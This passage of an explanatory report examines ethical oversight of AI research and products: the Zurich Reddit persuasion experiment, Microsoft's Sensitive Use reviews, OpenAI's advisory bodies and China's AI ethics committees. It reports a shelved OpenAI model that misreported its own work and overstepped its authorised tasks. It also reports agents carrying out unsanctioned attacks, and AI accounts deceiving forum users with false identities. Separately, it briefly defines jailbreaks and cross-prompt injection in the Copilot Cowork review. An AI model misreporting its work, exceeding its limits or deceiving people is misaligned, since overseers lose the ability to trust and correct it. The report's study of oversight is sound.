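The researchers said that they didn't write the comments but "manually reviewed each comment posted" to make sure it wasn't harmful. If they did, a person could have stopped any comment before a member saw it, which meets the strict definition of having a human in the loop.

The claim of human review is believable, since 1,783 comments in four months is about 15 a day. But the draft's diagram of the process shows no human check. The winning reply goes straight from the tournament to a "semi-automated account", which posts it after a random delay centred on about 15 minutes. A reviewer could read a comment in that time, but only if she was available whenever one was due. The draft also claims that a researcher reviewed "all generated comments", which at 16 replies per post would mean about 17,000. The researchers probably meant only the winning replies.

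The Decoder reports that one of the accounts argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers insisted that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. Either the reviewer missed this comment, or she approved it because she defined harm very narrowly. The draft doesn't give her criteria or the number of comments she rejected, so nobody can estimate what share of harmful comments she caught.

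She also had a conflict of interest, because her team wanted to measure how persuasive the models could be, and a moving story about abuse might win a delta. The false identities were part of the design, so she had no reason to treat them as errors.

Even if the check had worked perfectly and every comment had been polite, accurate about public facts and harmless to read, the researchers would still have experimented on more than a thousand people who had never agreed to take part. No reviewer could have corrected that by reading comments. Someone would also have needed to stop the comment about disabled people even if every member had signed a consent form. The Zurich team claimed to have human oversight, and may well have had it, but the ethical oversight failed.

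### When researchers may deceive people

Research ethics doesn't forbid all deception. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva who sits on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, set out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Researchers may go without consent if:

- the study carries only the sort of risk that people face in daily life;
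- no other scientific method can answer the question;
- the knowledge is worth the loss of consent; and
- the researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

A study inside a community also needs permission from whoever protects it, as a study in a school needs permission from the school.

The researchers thought the risk was low because people come to this forum to hear arguments against their own views. This reasoning is fair for the generic comments but much weaker for a machine that poses as a trauma counsellor. Hurst thinks that pose alone would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports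 that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, also rejected the "low risk" label and pointed to the forum's reaction as evidence of harm. Neither side measured how members fared after reading the comments, so the university's word "minimal" is a judgement.

The researchers' best argument concerned Hurst's second condition. Most earlier experiments used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed and may not have responded as they would at home. A real propagandist also wouldn't tell people what he was doing. The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. But a test on old posts can't show how the people who wrote them would have responded to the model.

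*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a later experiment that comes closer to what the Zurich team wanted. Participants agreed to hold text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model, so disclosure didn't spoil the comparison. They still knew they were in a study, and on that point the Zurich researchers' objection stands. The remaining disagreement is about how valuable it is to learn what people do when they suspect nothing.

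In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers argued that the benefits of the study "substantially outweigh" the risks, partly because the findings could help forums defend themselves against malicious bots. The moderators answered that the research showed nothing new. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding fits with laboratory experiments. This lends some support to both sides, because it makes the result more credible but less necessary. The forum's members bore the burden of the experiment, and the public received only an unreviewed draft.

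The researchers planned to tell people afterwards and asked the moderators to help. But someone who posted once in December could easily miss a notice to the whole forum, and the notice wouldn't by itself give her a way to withdraw her data.

### The forum's rules

The researchers admitted that they had broken r/ChangeMyView's ban on AI comments and argued that the importance of the topic justified it. But the ban protected the people they were studying. Breaking a website's rules isn't always wrong in research. Many people would support a team that created fake job applicants to test whether a recruitment site discriminates, even if this broke the site's terms, because the rule would shield a company from scrutiny.

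One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to supply data and help, especially to researchers who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. But they would have declined this study, so the researchers might not have wanted to ask, though a likely refusal is a poor reason for not asking.

The university and the moderators also disagreed about publication. The university reasoned that the harm had already been done and the knowledge was useful. The moderators thought publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar studies. Both arguments have merit, but the moderators' is stronger when a committee can't stop a study in advance, because losing the paper is then one of the few penalties researchers have reason to fear.

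### Harm to a forum as well as its members

Most of this argument concerns the people who read the comments. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about the forum, which works only if members trust that they are arguing with other people. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, extends the concern to the marginalised people whom the models impersonated and to researchers, whom the public may become less willing to trust.

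An ethics committee that weighs only the risks to each participant can miss harm to the community. For example, a false story about surviving rape might do little harm to any single reader but still make members doubt true accounts that others post later.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines the harm a project could do to society and makes funding depend on the researchers' response. In the Zurich case, such a panel could have asked what would happen to the forum once its members learned of the experiment, and whether a tested method for winning arguments with fake identities would help propagandists.

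The link to funding would also have given the panel some leverage, which the Zurich committee lacked, because researchers are less likely to ignore a condition on a grant than advice. But researchers can respond to a panel without changing their plans, and the panel loses much of its influence once it has released the money. A promise to use "values based arguments" would have satisfied the panel in April, but the researchers later switched to personalised ones. Someone would have had to check the project again once the comments had started.

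### Ethics review since the experiment

The Zurich committee announced in April 2025 that it would review projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. Coordination would have alerted the moderators to this study, and they would have objected. But the announcement didn't make the committee's advice binding, so a researcher could presumably still proceed despite a community's objection.

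The University of Zurich's guide to using AI, *Leitfaden zur Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (28 April 2026), requires people to declare AI-generated content that they publish without substantial changes. Read literally, this would cover the Reddit comments. But it is a general rule about using AI and leaves open whether an ethics committee could grant an exception for an experiment that depends on secrecy.

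The Coalition also wants review boards and journals to be especially vigilant about research with generative AI, and regulators to make experiments on the public more transparent. It suspects that companies are running many more unethical experiments of this kind, with even less oversight than academics have, though it gives no number.

Other researchers have run large persuasion experiments with their participants' consent. Besides the study of text conversations, these include *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

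| Study | Who reviewed it | What protected participants |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Committees at Oxford and MIT, and a board at the UK AI Security Institute | Informed consent |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | A committee at Oxford and the institute's board | Informed consent, though people weren't told whether their partner was human |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people* | The institute's board | Informed consent and a debriefing |
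| *Large language models can effectively convince people* | MIT's committee, which judged it exempt | Consent with a warning about inaccurate information, openness about the AI, and a corrective debriefing |

Consent was already normal in this field, and the Zurich team departed from it. The reference number of Oxford's approval for *The Levers of Political Persuasion* suggests that the application dates from 2024, before the Zurich experiment became public, so these precautions should not be credited to the scandal.

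The study of conspiracy theories is the most instructive comparison. Its researchers had models argue for claims that might be false, which sounds more dangerous than debating teachers' pay on Reddit. MIT's committee classed it as exempt, a category that American universities use for research that doesn't need full review. Yet its participants knew that they were talking to an AI, were warned that it might mislead them, and were given a correction before they left. The Zurich study went before a committee that recognised the difficulty and gave sensible advice, but its participants got none of these protections. A committee's scrutiny evidently matters less than what the researchers then do, unless the committee can make them follow its advice.

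Many studies may never reach a committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of research using Reddit data, in which only 13.9 per cent of the studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar. Some of the others may have had approval without mentioning it, and reading public posts is far less intrusive than replying to them under a false name. But language models have made replying easy too. A researcher used to collecting posts without asking anyone could now run an experiment like Zurich's in an afternoon, and might not think to ask a committee first.

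## Ethical review inside companies at Microsoft and OpenAI

When a company changes a chatbot, it also experiments on strangers, usually many more than the Zurich researchers reached. Some AI companies have set up their own reviewers to judge such plans. Microsoft has an internal office whose employees examine risky projects as a regular step before release. OpenAI has a council of outside experts who advise it on users' well-being but have no formal say over what it launches.

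### What Microsoft's reviewers look at

A project at Microsoft needs a "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets one of three criteria, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) sets out with examples. The project could:

- have serious consequences for someone's legal status or life chances, like a system that decides which patients get health care first;
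- cause significant physical or psychological injury, like a system that issues safety alerts in a factory;
- restrict or undermine human rights, like cameras in public places that could limit people's right to assemble.

According to Microsoft's filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the project's team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and take extra steps. The office's Sensitive Uses team then works with the developers on the risks. Senior executives oversee the wider programme through a council that meets quarterly, and the council's leaders regularly meet a committee of Microsoft's board. The reviewers are outside the project team, but they work for Microsoft, which hopes to profit from the project.

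The team has received more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450, or about nine a week, from July 2025 to June 2026. Of that year's cases, over 30 per cent concerned agents or other systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30 per cent involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, roughly 28 cases, were in health care and life sciences.

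Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features also went through a broader review before release, in which employees answer a few factual questions and software assigns requirements based on their answers. Microsoft has added quality checks to the process, and it needs them because a team that describes its product too mildly could get lighter requirements than it should. Draft One's block on felony reports has the same weakness, since it depends on what the officer enters.

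### The review of Copilot Cowork

One case Microsoft describes is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office work. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities, but doesn't specify which of the three criteria it met.

The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks products to find weaknesses. They were concerned about harmful content, unreliable work and two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to ignore its restrictions. In a cross-prompt injection, the agent reads something from outside, such as an email, and follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in it.

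The developers then tested Cowork and added safeguards. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. It can access only the files that the user can access, and it warns the user about suspected hidden instructions. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

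The refusal to evaluate employees is the clearest ethical limit, because it protects people who aren't using the product and might never see what it wrote about them. The approval step is less reassuring, because Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw, and a vague original request could leave Cowork to guess what the user has permitted. Microsoft reports that its tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but gives no figures or baseline, so outsiders can't judge whether Cowork was ready in June even though they can follow the steps of the review.

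Another Sensitive Use review covered Copilot Health, which lets people combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers and developers worried that it would rely on poor sources or answer without asking for important details. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long-haul flight. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate it, and first offered it only to selected American adults. These precautions are useful, but they all concern how well the product works. A hospital ethics committee might have started by asking whether people should give their medical records to a chatbot at all, which the published case study doesn't discuss.

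### Whether Microsoft's reviewers can refuse

Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Sensitive Uses team's work as "hands-on counseling", which sounds advisory. In 2023, Microsoft claimed that it had declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, but this does not show that its reviewers had the power to reject projects.

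In its 2026 account of the programme, Microsoft breaks down the 450 cases by technology and type of customer but not by outcome, so readers can't tell how many projects the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped. A count of refusals would help, but it would be hard to interpret. A low count might mean that the reviewers were timid, or that teams were dropping their worst ideas before submitting them. The high approval rate for coding agents' prompts was ambiguous in the same way.

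Microsoft could learn more by giving outside reviewers the original documents for 45 randomly chosen cases without the decisions. If the reviewers would have refused ten projects that Microsoft approved, someone would at least have to explain the difference.

### OpenAI's council of experts

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025. The members' job is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). OpenAI writes, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council's review is advisory, like the Zurich committee's.

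Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight members:

- David Bickham, of Harvard and the Digital Wellness Lab;
- Mathilde Cerioli, of the children's AI charity everyone.AI;
- Munmun De Choudhury, of Georgia Tech;
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, of Hunter College;
- Sara Johansen, of Stanford;
- David Mohr, of Northwestern;
- Andrew Przybylski, of Oxford;
- Robert Ross, a public health expert.

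A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists only six, leaving out Johansen and Przybylski, and gives no reason.

*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reports that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention. One council member, De Choudhury, said that a bond with a machine can be better than none for people who lack human connection.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults hours after the company introduced the council. He did not warn his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

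### The warning of January 2026

The Journal reported that OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January 2026 and that its members unanimously objected. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

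Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives the same account but also relies on the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI has confirmed that it planned the mode and then delayed it. The vote, the member's warning and the decision to proceed anyway come from the Journal's reporting.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age check had at one point mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the around 100 million users under 18 each week would have access to erotic chats, though not all of them would look for any. In the reply reported by Engadget, OpenAI said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, but it neither confirmed nor disputed the 12 per cent figure.

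OpenAI could catch more minors by making the check stricter, but it would then misclassify more adults. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Roughly 800 million of them are adults. If the check wrongly treats 5 per cent of these adults as minors, it misclassifies 40 million people. Under the two-bell-curve model used earlier for the hospital letters, cutting the share of missed minors from 12 to 1 per cent without improving the check would raise the share of misclassified adults from 5 to about 31 per cent, or roughly 250 million people. Some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT mistook them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

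### Why OpenAI postponed the plan

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman declared a "code red" that month and told staff to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT, and that the launch moved to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also cited internal concerns and technical challenges.

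The company later put the mode on indefinite hold, soon after scrapping its video app, Sora, and turning towards business customers. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, investors had also been worried about the mode. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained.

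The postponement is what the council wanted, but OpenAI had other reasons for it.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | What would help settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The council's advice | The unanimous warning came less than three months before the March postponement | Messages from those months in which managers changed the plan because of the warning |
| Technical problems | The reported error rate, and trouble blocking scenarios that involved abuse or lack of consent | A target for the age check, and what OpenAI did once the check met it |
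| Commercial priorities | OpenAI's own explanation, the earlier delay and the end of Sora | Records of when staff moved to other work, and whether the safety problems were still unsolved |

The timing is some evidence against the council's influence. Its January warning can't explain the December delay, and OpenAI seems to have kept working on the mode after the warning. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that the site found code pointing to a "Naughty chats" feature in February, though developers could have written it before the warning.

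Commercial priorities probably explain the delays best, but the three reasons can work together. A manager choosing which products to drop will look first at those that bring trouble, and the council had described the trouble in detail. The Journal's report also appeared before the indefinite hold, so OpenAI knew that if a teenager came to harm, people would ask why it had ignored its own experts. Advisers with no formal power can still affect a decision if their advice becomes public, but the council can't count on publicity, since OpenAI didn't publish the warning.

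The technical problem may also have persisted after priorities changed. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on 7 October that Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, had found that the promised guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working properly. This suggests that OpenAI still struggles to protect minors even in a product meant for them, though it doesn't show how well the age check works.

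### A committee that can delay a model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the council. In September 2024, the company made it an independent board committee with the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns, as the journalist Peters reported. Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other members named were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations of major new models.

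| Body | Members | What they judge | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team | Employees outside the product team | Projects that meet one of three criteria | Guidance and extra steps, with no published count of refusals |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Outside experts | Plans and questions that OpenAI brings to them | Advice only |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the board | Safety evaluations of major models | Can delay a launch |

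This committee's decision to delay a launch is binding, at least for a time, but the committee may never have considered adult mode. The mode would have relaxed the rules on what ChatGPT may write, which OpenAI could do without releasing a major new model. The experts who did examine the plan couldn't delay it.

The committee also depends on what company leaders tell it. If a briefing left out a worrying test, the members would have no reason to use their power, because they largely lack the original records to check the briefing against.

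### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests, which measure how far a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking.

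Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the press the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and a longer Greek account from Reporter.gr, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, both attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming the person or committee that made it. Jain, Altman, the Safety and Security Committee, or several of them together may have made it.

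That gap makes it hard to say whether this was ethical oversight. It could still have been, even though the tests were technical, because the tests alone didn't determine the decision. Jain described a trade-off between a model that stays within its limits and one that gives up lazily when it meets an obstacle. Somebody had to decide how much unauthorised action users and outsiders should tolerate in exchange for a more persistent agent, which is partly a moral judgement.

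A refusal, like any vote on a release, counts as ethical oversight only if the people who decided were not also running the project. A refusal by the board's committee would count, and so would one by Jain's team if it was separate from the project and had the authority to refuse.

The standard they applied is also unclear. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes. On the day OpenAI shelved the newer model, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept one model and reject the next, but outsiders would need the test results and the threshold to check those reasons.

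Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model even though the decision was likely to hurt the company. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He still thinks that no private company should decide whether such a model is safe to release, because even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, its competitors have strong reasons to launch first. He wants governments to assess models and make that decision.

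### Reputation or restraint

Critics argue that company ethics bodies do more to protect a firm's reputation than to restrain the firm. This criticism fits OpenAI's council fairly well. OpenAI chose the members, publicised their appointment and announced erotica the same day. In its February update, OpenAI credited the council with helping to develop a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. It didn't mention that the council had objected to adult mode a month earlier. If a company publishes its advisers' help but not their objections, the public will think the advisers agree with the company more than they do.

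Research suggests that ethics staff are often hindered by how companies work, and not only by bad faith. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to show results where managers rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who raised concerns took a personal risk. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of what hinders ethics staff than of how often they fail.

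Some of this has parallels at OpenAI, though the evidence is weaker. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, in 2024 the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, and moved the work elsewhere after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who opposed adult mode, later lost her job. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but whatever the reason, her dismissal may have made colleagues who shared her doubts more cautious.

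Defenders of internal review reply that insiders see plans early enough to change them. This is true of some of the work at both companies. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked several future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their answers shaped the wording of the messages to parents. In 2025, Microsoft started a programme to advise teams on new abilities, such as memory that lasts between conversations, before it had formal rules for them. An outside regulator might see such a product only when it was nearly finished and expensive to change.

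In these examples, though, the advisers influenced how the company built something it already wanted to build. With adult mode, they objected to OpenAI building it at all, and the company told them its decision before they had finished objecting. Early access is most valuable when reviewers can also reject a product. Without that power, early access may even make them less willing to object, because they would be criticising a product they helped design.

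### Letting outsiders in

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that Altman endorsed the call to slow down, and Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that he pledged OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

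Microsoft already uses outside testers. It reports that over the past year it worked with ten firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological weapons. An evaluator based inside a company could see more than a visiting one, including tests that the company would rather not repeat. Such access might have helped in July, when OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

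Even evaluators who see everything would still only be advisers if the company could launch over their objections. Their influence would depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can publish a warning before a launch. The UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra came out after the company had released the model, too late to affect that decision.

The pledges could make a practical difference if the evaluators could report directly to a body like the Safety and Security Committee, which would then hear from someone other than the company's leaders. The companies would also need to let the evaluators examine new features as well as new models, or a plan like adult mode could still avoid review. But the pledges are voluntary, so companies can abandon them at any time, whereas they can't simply dismiss an ethics committee that the law requires.

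## China's compulsory ethics committees for AI

In China, many organisations that develop AI must now submit risky projects to an ethics committee, which can reject them. This duty comes from trial measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments issued. The official text, which appears in *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics (中国科学院物理研究所), is dated 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced the measures on 3 April.

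The AI measures are based on 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the science ministry's general rules on research ethics, which cover research ranging from animal experiments to gene editing. The general rules still apply to anything the AI measures don't cover. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), published in the journal *Chinese Medical Ethics*, credits the general rules with introducing expert re-examination, a second review for higher-risk projects.

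The industry ministry (工业和信息化部) argues in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes have become more serious as AI spreads, and that ethics review will guard against such harm while helping the industry to develop. It also wants to keep compliance costs down, so under the measures it promises support for small companies and better tools for assessing risk. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, quoted in Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026), similarly wants regulation that encourages innovation and accepts failure.

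### Who needs a committee

China's new rules on AI ethics review refer back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only where an organisation's AI research touches on "ethically sensitive" areas. Neither set of rules defines these areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial English translation, describes the duty more broadly, as covering every university, research institute and company that develops AI.

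A project needs review if it takes place in mainland China and may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Other laws can add to this list. An AI system built to comfort lonely people probably needs review, but one that forecasts demand for screws probably does not.

A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. It must include both men and women and someone from outside the organisation. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The organisation provides the staff, office and money, and must ensure the committee can work independently.

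If an organisation has no committee, or its committee can't do the work, it can commission an outside service centre. Provincial authorities or national ministries set up and supervise these centres within existing institutions. People who don't belong to any organisation must use one.

### A companion chatbot applies for approval

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou plans a chatbot that will act as a companion. It will remember what users say about their lives, comfort them when they are upset and send them a message every evening. The project leader has to submit:

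- a plan covering the purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, sources of data, tests, intended product and expected users;
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with arrangements for monitoring, preventing and responding to them;
- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but they must pass it to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse it. The companion could affect vulnerable people's emotions every day, so it should go to a full meeting from the start.

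At least five members from the different professional fields must attend that meeting. Under the 2023 rules, any decision needs two-thirds of those present. If five attend, approval requires four votes, so two members can block it but a single outsider can't. A three-to-two vote would neither approve nor refuse the project, and the company still couldn't start.

The members have six criteria to consider.

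| Criterion | What they might ask about the companion |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does it relieve loneliness, or mainly keep people online? |
| Fairness | Does it respond less well to older people or those who write in dialect? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Can a user stop the evening messages, and what happens if she mentions suicide? |
| Transparency and explainability | Does she know how it works and what could go wrong? |
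| Accountability | Could staff reconstruct a conversation that ended badly? |
| Privacy | Who can read what she confides, and does the company train models on it? |

Traceability and privacy can conflict. The company needs detailed logs to trace a harmful reply, but logs of conversations with an AI companion contain people's most private thoughts. The measures call for both full traceability and adequate privacy but don't specify which takes priority. The committee might compromise by setting short storage times and letting staff open logs only after a complaint or an alert.

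The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, or longer for complex cases. It can approve the project, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it with reasons. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires a second review. Without that review, a company told to reduce emotional dependence could make a token change and still be approved.

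The company has three working days to appeal to the committee that made the decision. If the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days. People who might use the companion can't appeal against its approval, although the 2023 rules let anyone report an ethical violation to the organisation or the authorities.

### Whether outside experts examine it too

Three kinds of project need expert re-examination after the committee has passed them:

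1. human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life and health;
2. models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve danger or risks to health.

The companion is meant to affect emotions, but it may not be a "human–machine integration system", a term the measures do not define. The term suggests a closer connection than exchanging text messages, so a companion on a wristband that responded to the wearer's pulse would fit it better. Geopolitechs reads the list more loosely, as covering projects that affect "psychological behavior", which would include both companions.

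A text-only companion could also qualify under the second heading if it discussed politics with millions of people, or under the third if it decided by itself whether to call an ambulance. The company's own committee makes the first judgement about whether a project is on the list, so it helps decide whether outsiders will check its work. A committee that wanted to avoid outside review could read the first heading narrowly.

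If the companion is on the list, the company applies to the provincial authority, or to a national ministry if the company is state-owned and under central government. The authority appoints at least five experts, none from the original committee. They check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The authority has 30 days to reply, so the two reviews together could take about two months.

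The committee then makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. Starting a listed project without passing both stages is a violation, so a negative opinion works as a veto. The panel's review is the most independent part of the system because the company doesn't choose the panel.

A public chatbot may be exempt from re-examination, however. Article 26 allows organisations to skip it when a project already requires registration, filing or official approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, provided that this process also covers ethics. The companion could well qualify because it is a generative AI service. The 2023 rules had a similar exemption but mentioned only "administrative approval and similar measures", while the new text also lists registration and filing.

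The registration authority is at least outside the company, but its officials may concentrate on illegal content and know little about emotional dependence. A panel of specialists, by contrast, would have to assess whether the committee had judged that risk properly. The exemption saves companies duplicate paperwork, which was one of the ministry's aims, but it is reasonable only if the two checks examine the same things.

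The company's own committee still has to approve the project in either case. A listed project apparently keeps its more frequent follow-up reviews, because those depend on the list and not on whether a panel met.

### How to prove that users have control

The third criterion requires the committee to ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in the basic operation of the system, and whether the company has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. Ethical oversight here includes a check on human oversight, because committee members who will never see a conversation have to judge whether anyone will be able to correct or stop one. Under EU law, the provider of hiring software makes that judgement itself.

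The focus on users is a problem for AI companions, because the person who can stop the system is also the person at risk. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the user has causal power because she can close the app, but emotional dependence weakens her self-control, which is another of their conditions. She may know that talking to a machine until three in the morning is bad for her and do it anyway. A working off switch is therefore necessary, but it is poor evidence that she is in control.

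A promise in the application that users can stop the service at any time is the weakest proof the committee could accept. The committee would do better to test the controls. A member could turn off the evening messages, delete a memory and check that both changes are still in place after an update. She could also say goodbye and see whether the chatbot tries to keep her talking.

To learn about dependence, the company would have to study people over time. It could ask consenting adults to use the companion for a month and then go a week without it, and compare the number who lasted the week with the number who had expected to. This would be research on people, so the committee would need to check the consent form and what help the participants could get.

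To test emergencies, actors could stage conversations in which they gradually reveal suicidal thoughts. The committee would want to know how often the system alerted a member of staff, how long that person took to respond and how many harmless conversations caused false alarms. A perfect score on a small test would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that missed one crisis in ten would still catch all of 30 staged crises about 4 per cent of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence would take about 300 staged crises without a miss.

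The company also needs enough people to answer the alerts. Suppose a million people use the companion each day and the system flags one in a thousand. If each alert takes five minutes, the alerts create about 83 hours of work a day, which requires 11 people on eight-hour shifts. A plan that lists three part-time moderators shouldn't pass, however good the software is.

Most of this evidence won't exist when the company applies, because the application describes a product it intends to build. The committee normally has 30 days, which is too short for a month-long trial. A sensible committee could send the plan back until it included the tests and a target for each, then approve the development work and hold an early follow-up review of the results before launch. The measures allow this because they set only a maximum interval between reviews.

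Common standards would help committees that lack the expertise to design such tests. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, told Zhu that abstract principles must become measurable technical indicators. A technician can measure how quickly a stop button works, but "emotional dependence" has no obvious unit. A company might also improve its score on whatever measure the standard used without making its users less dependent.

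### Reviews after approval

The committee must review approved projects at least every 12 months, or every six months if they are on the re-examination list. It checks whether the company has kept to the plan, whether its precautions work and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or end the project. At Penda, by contrast, most of the outside checks were part of the research and could stop when it ended.

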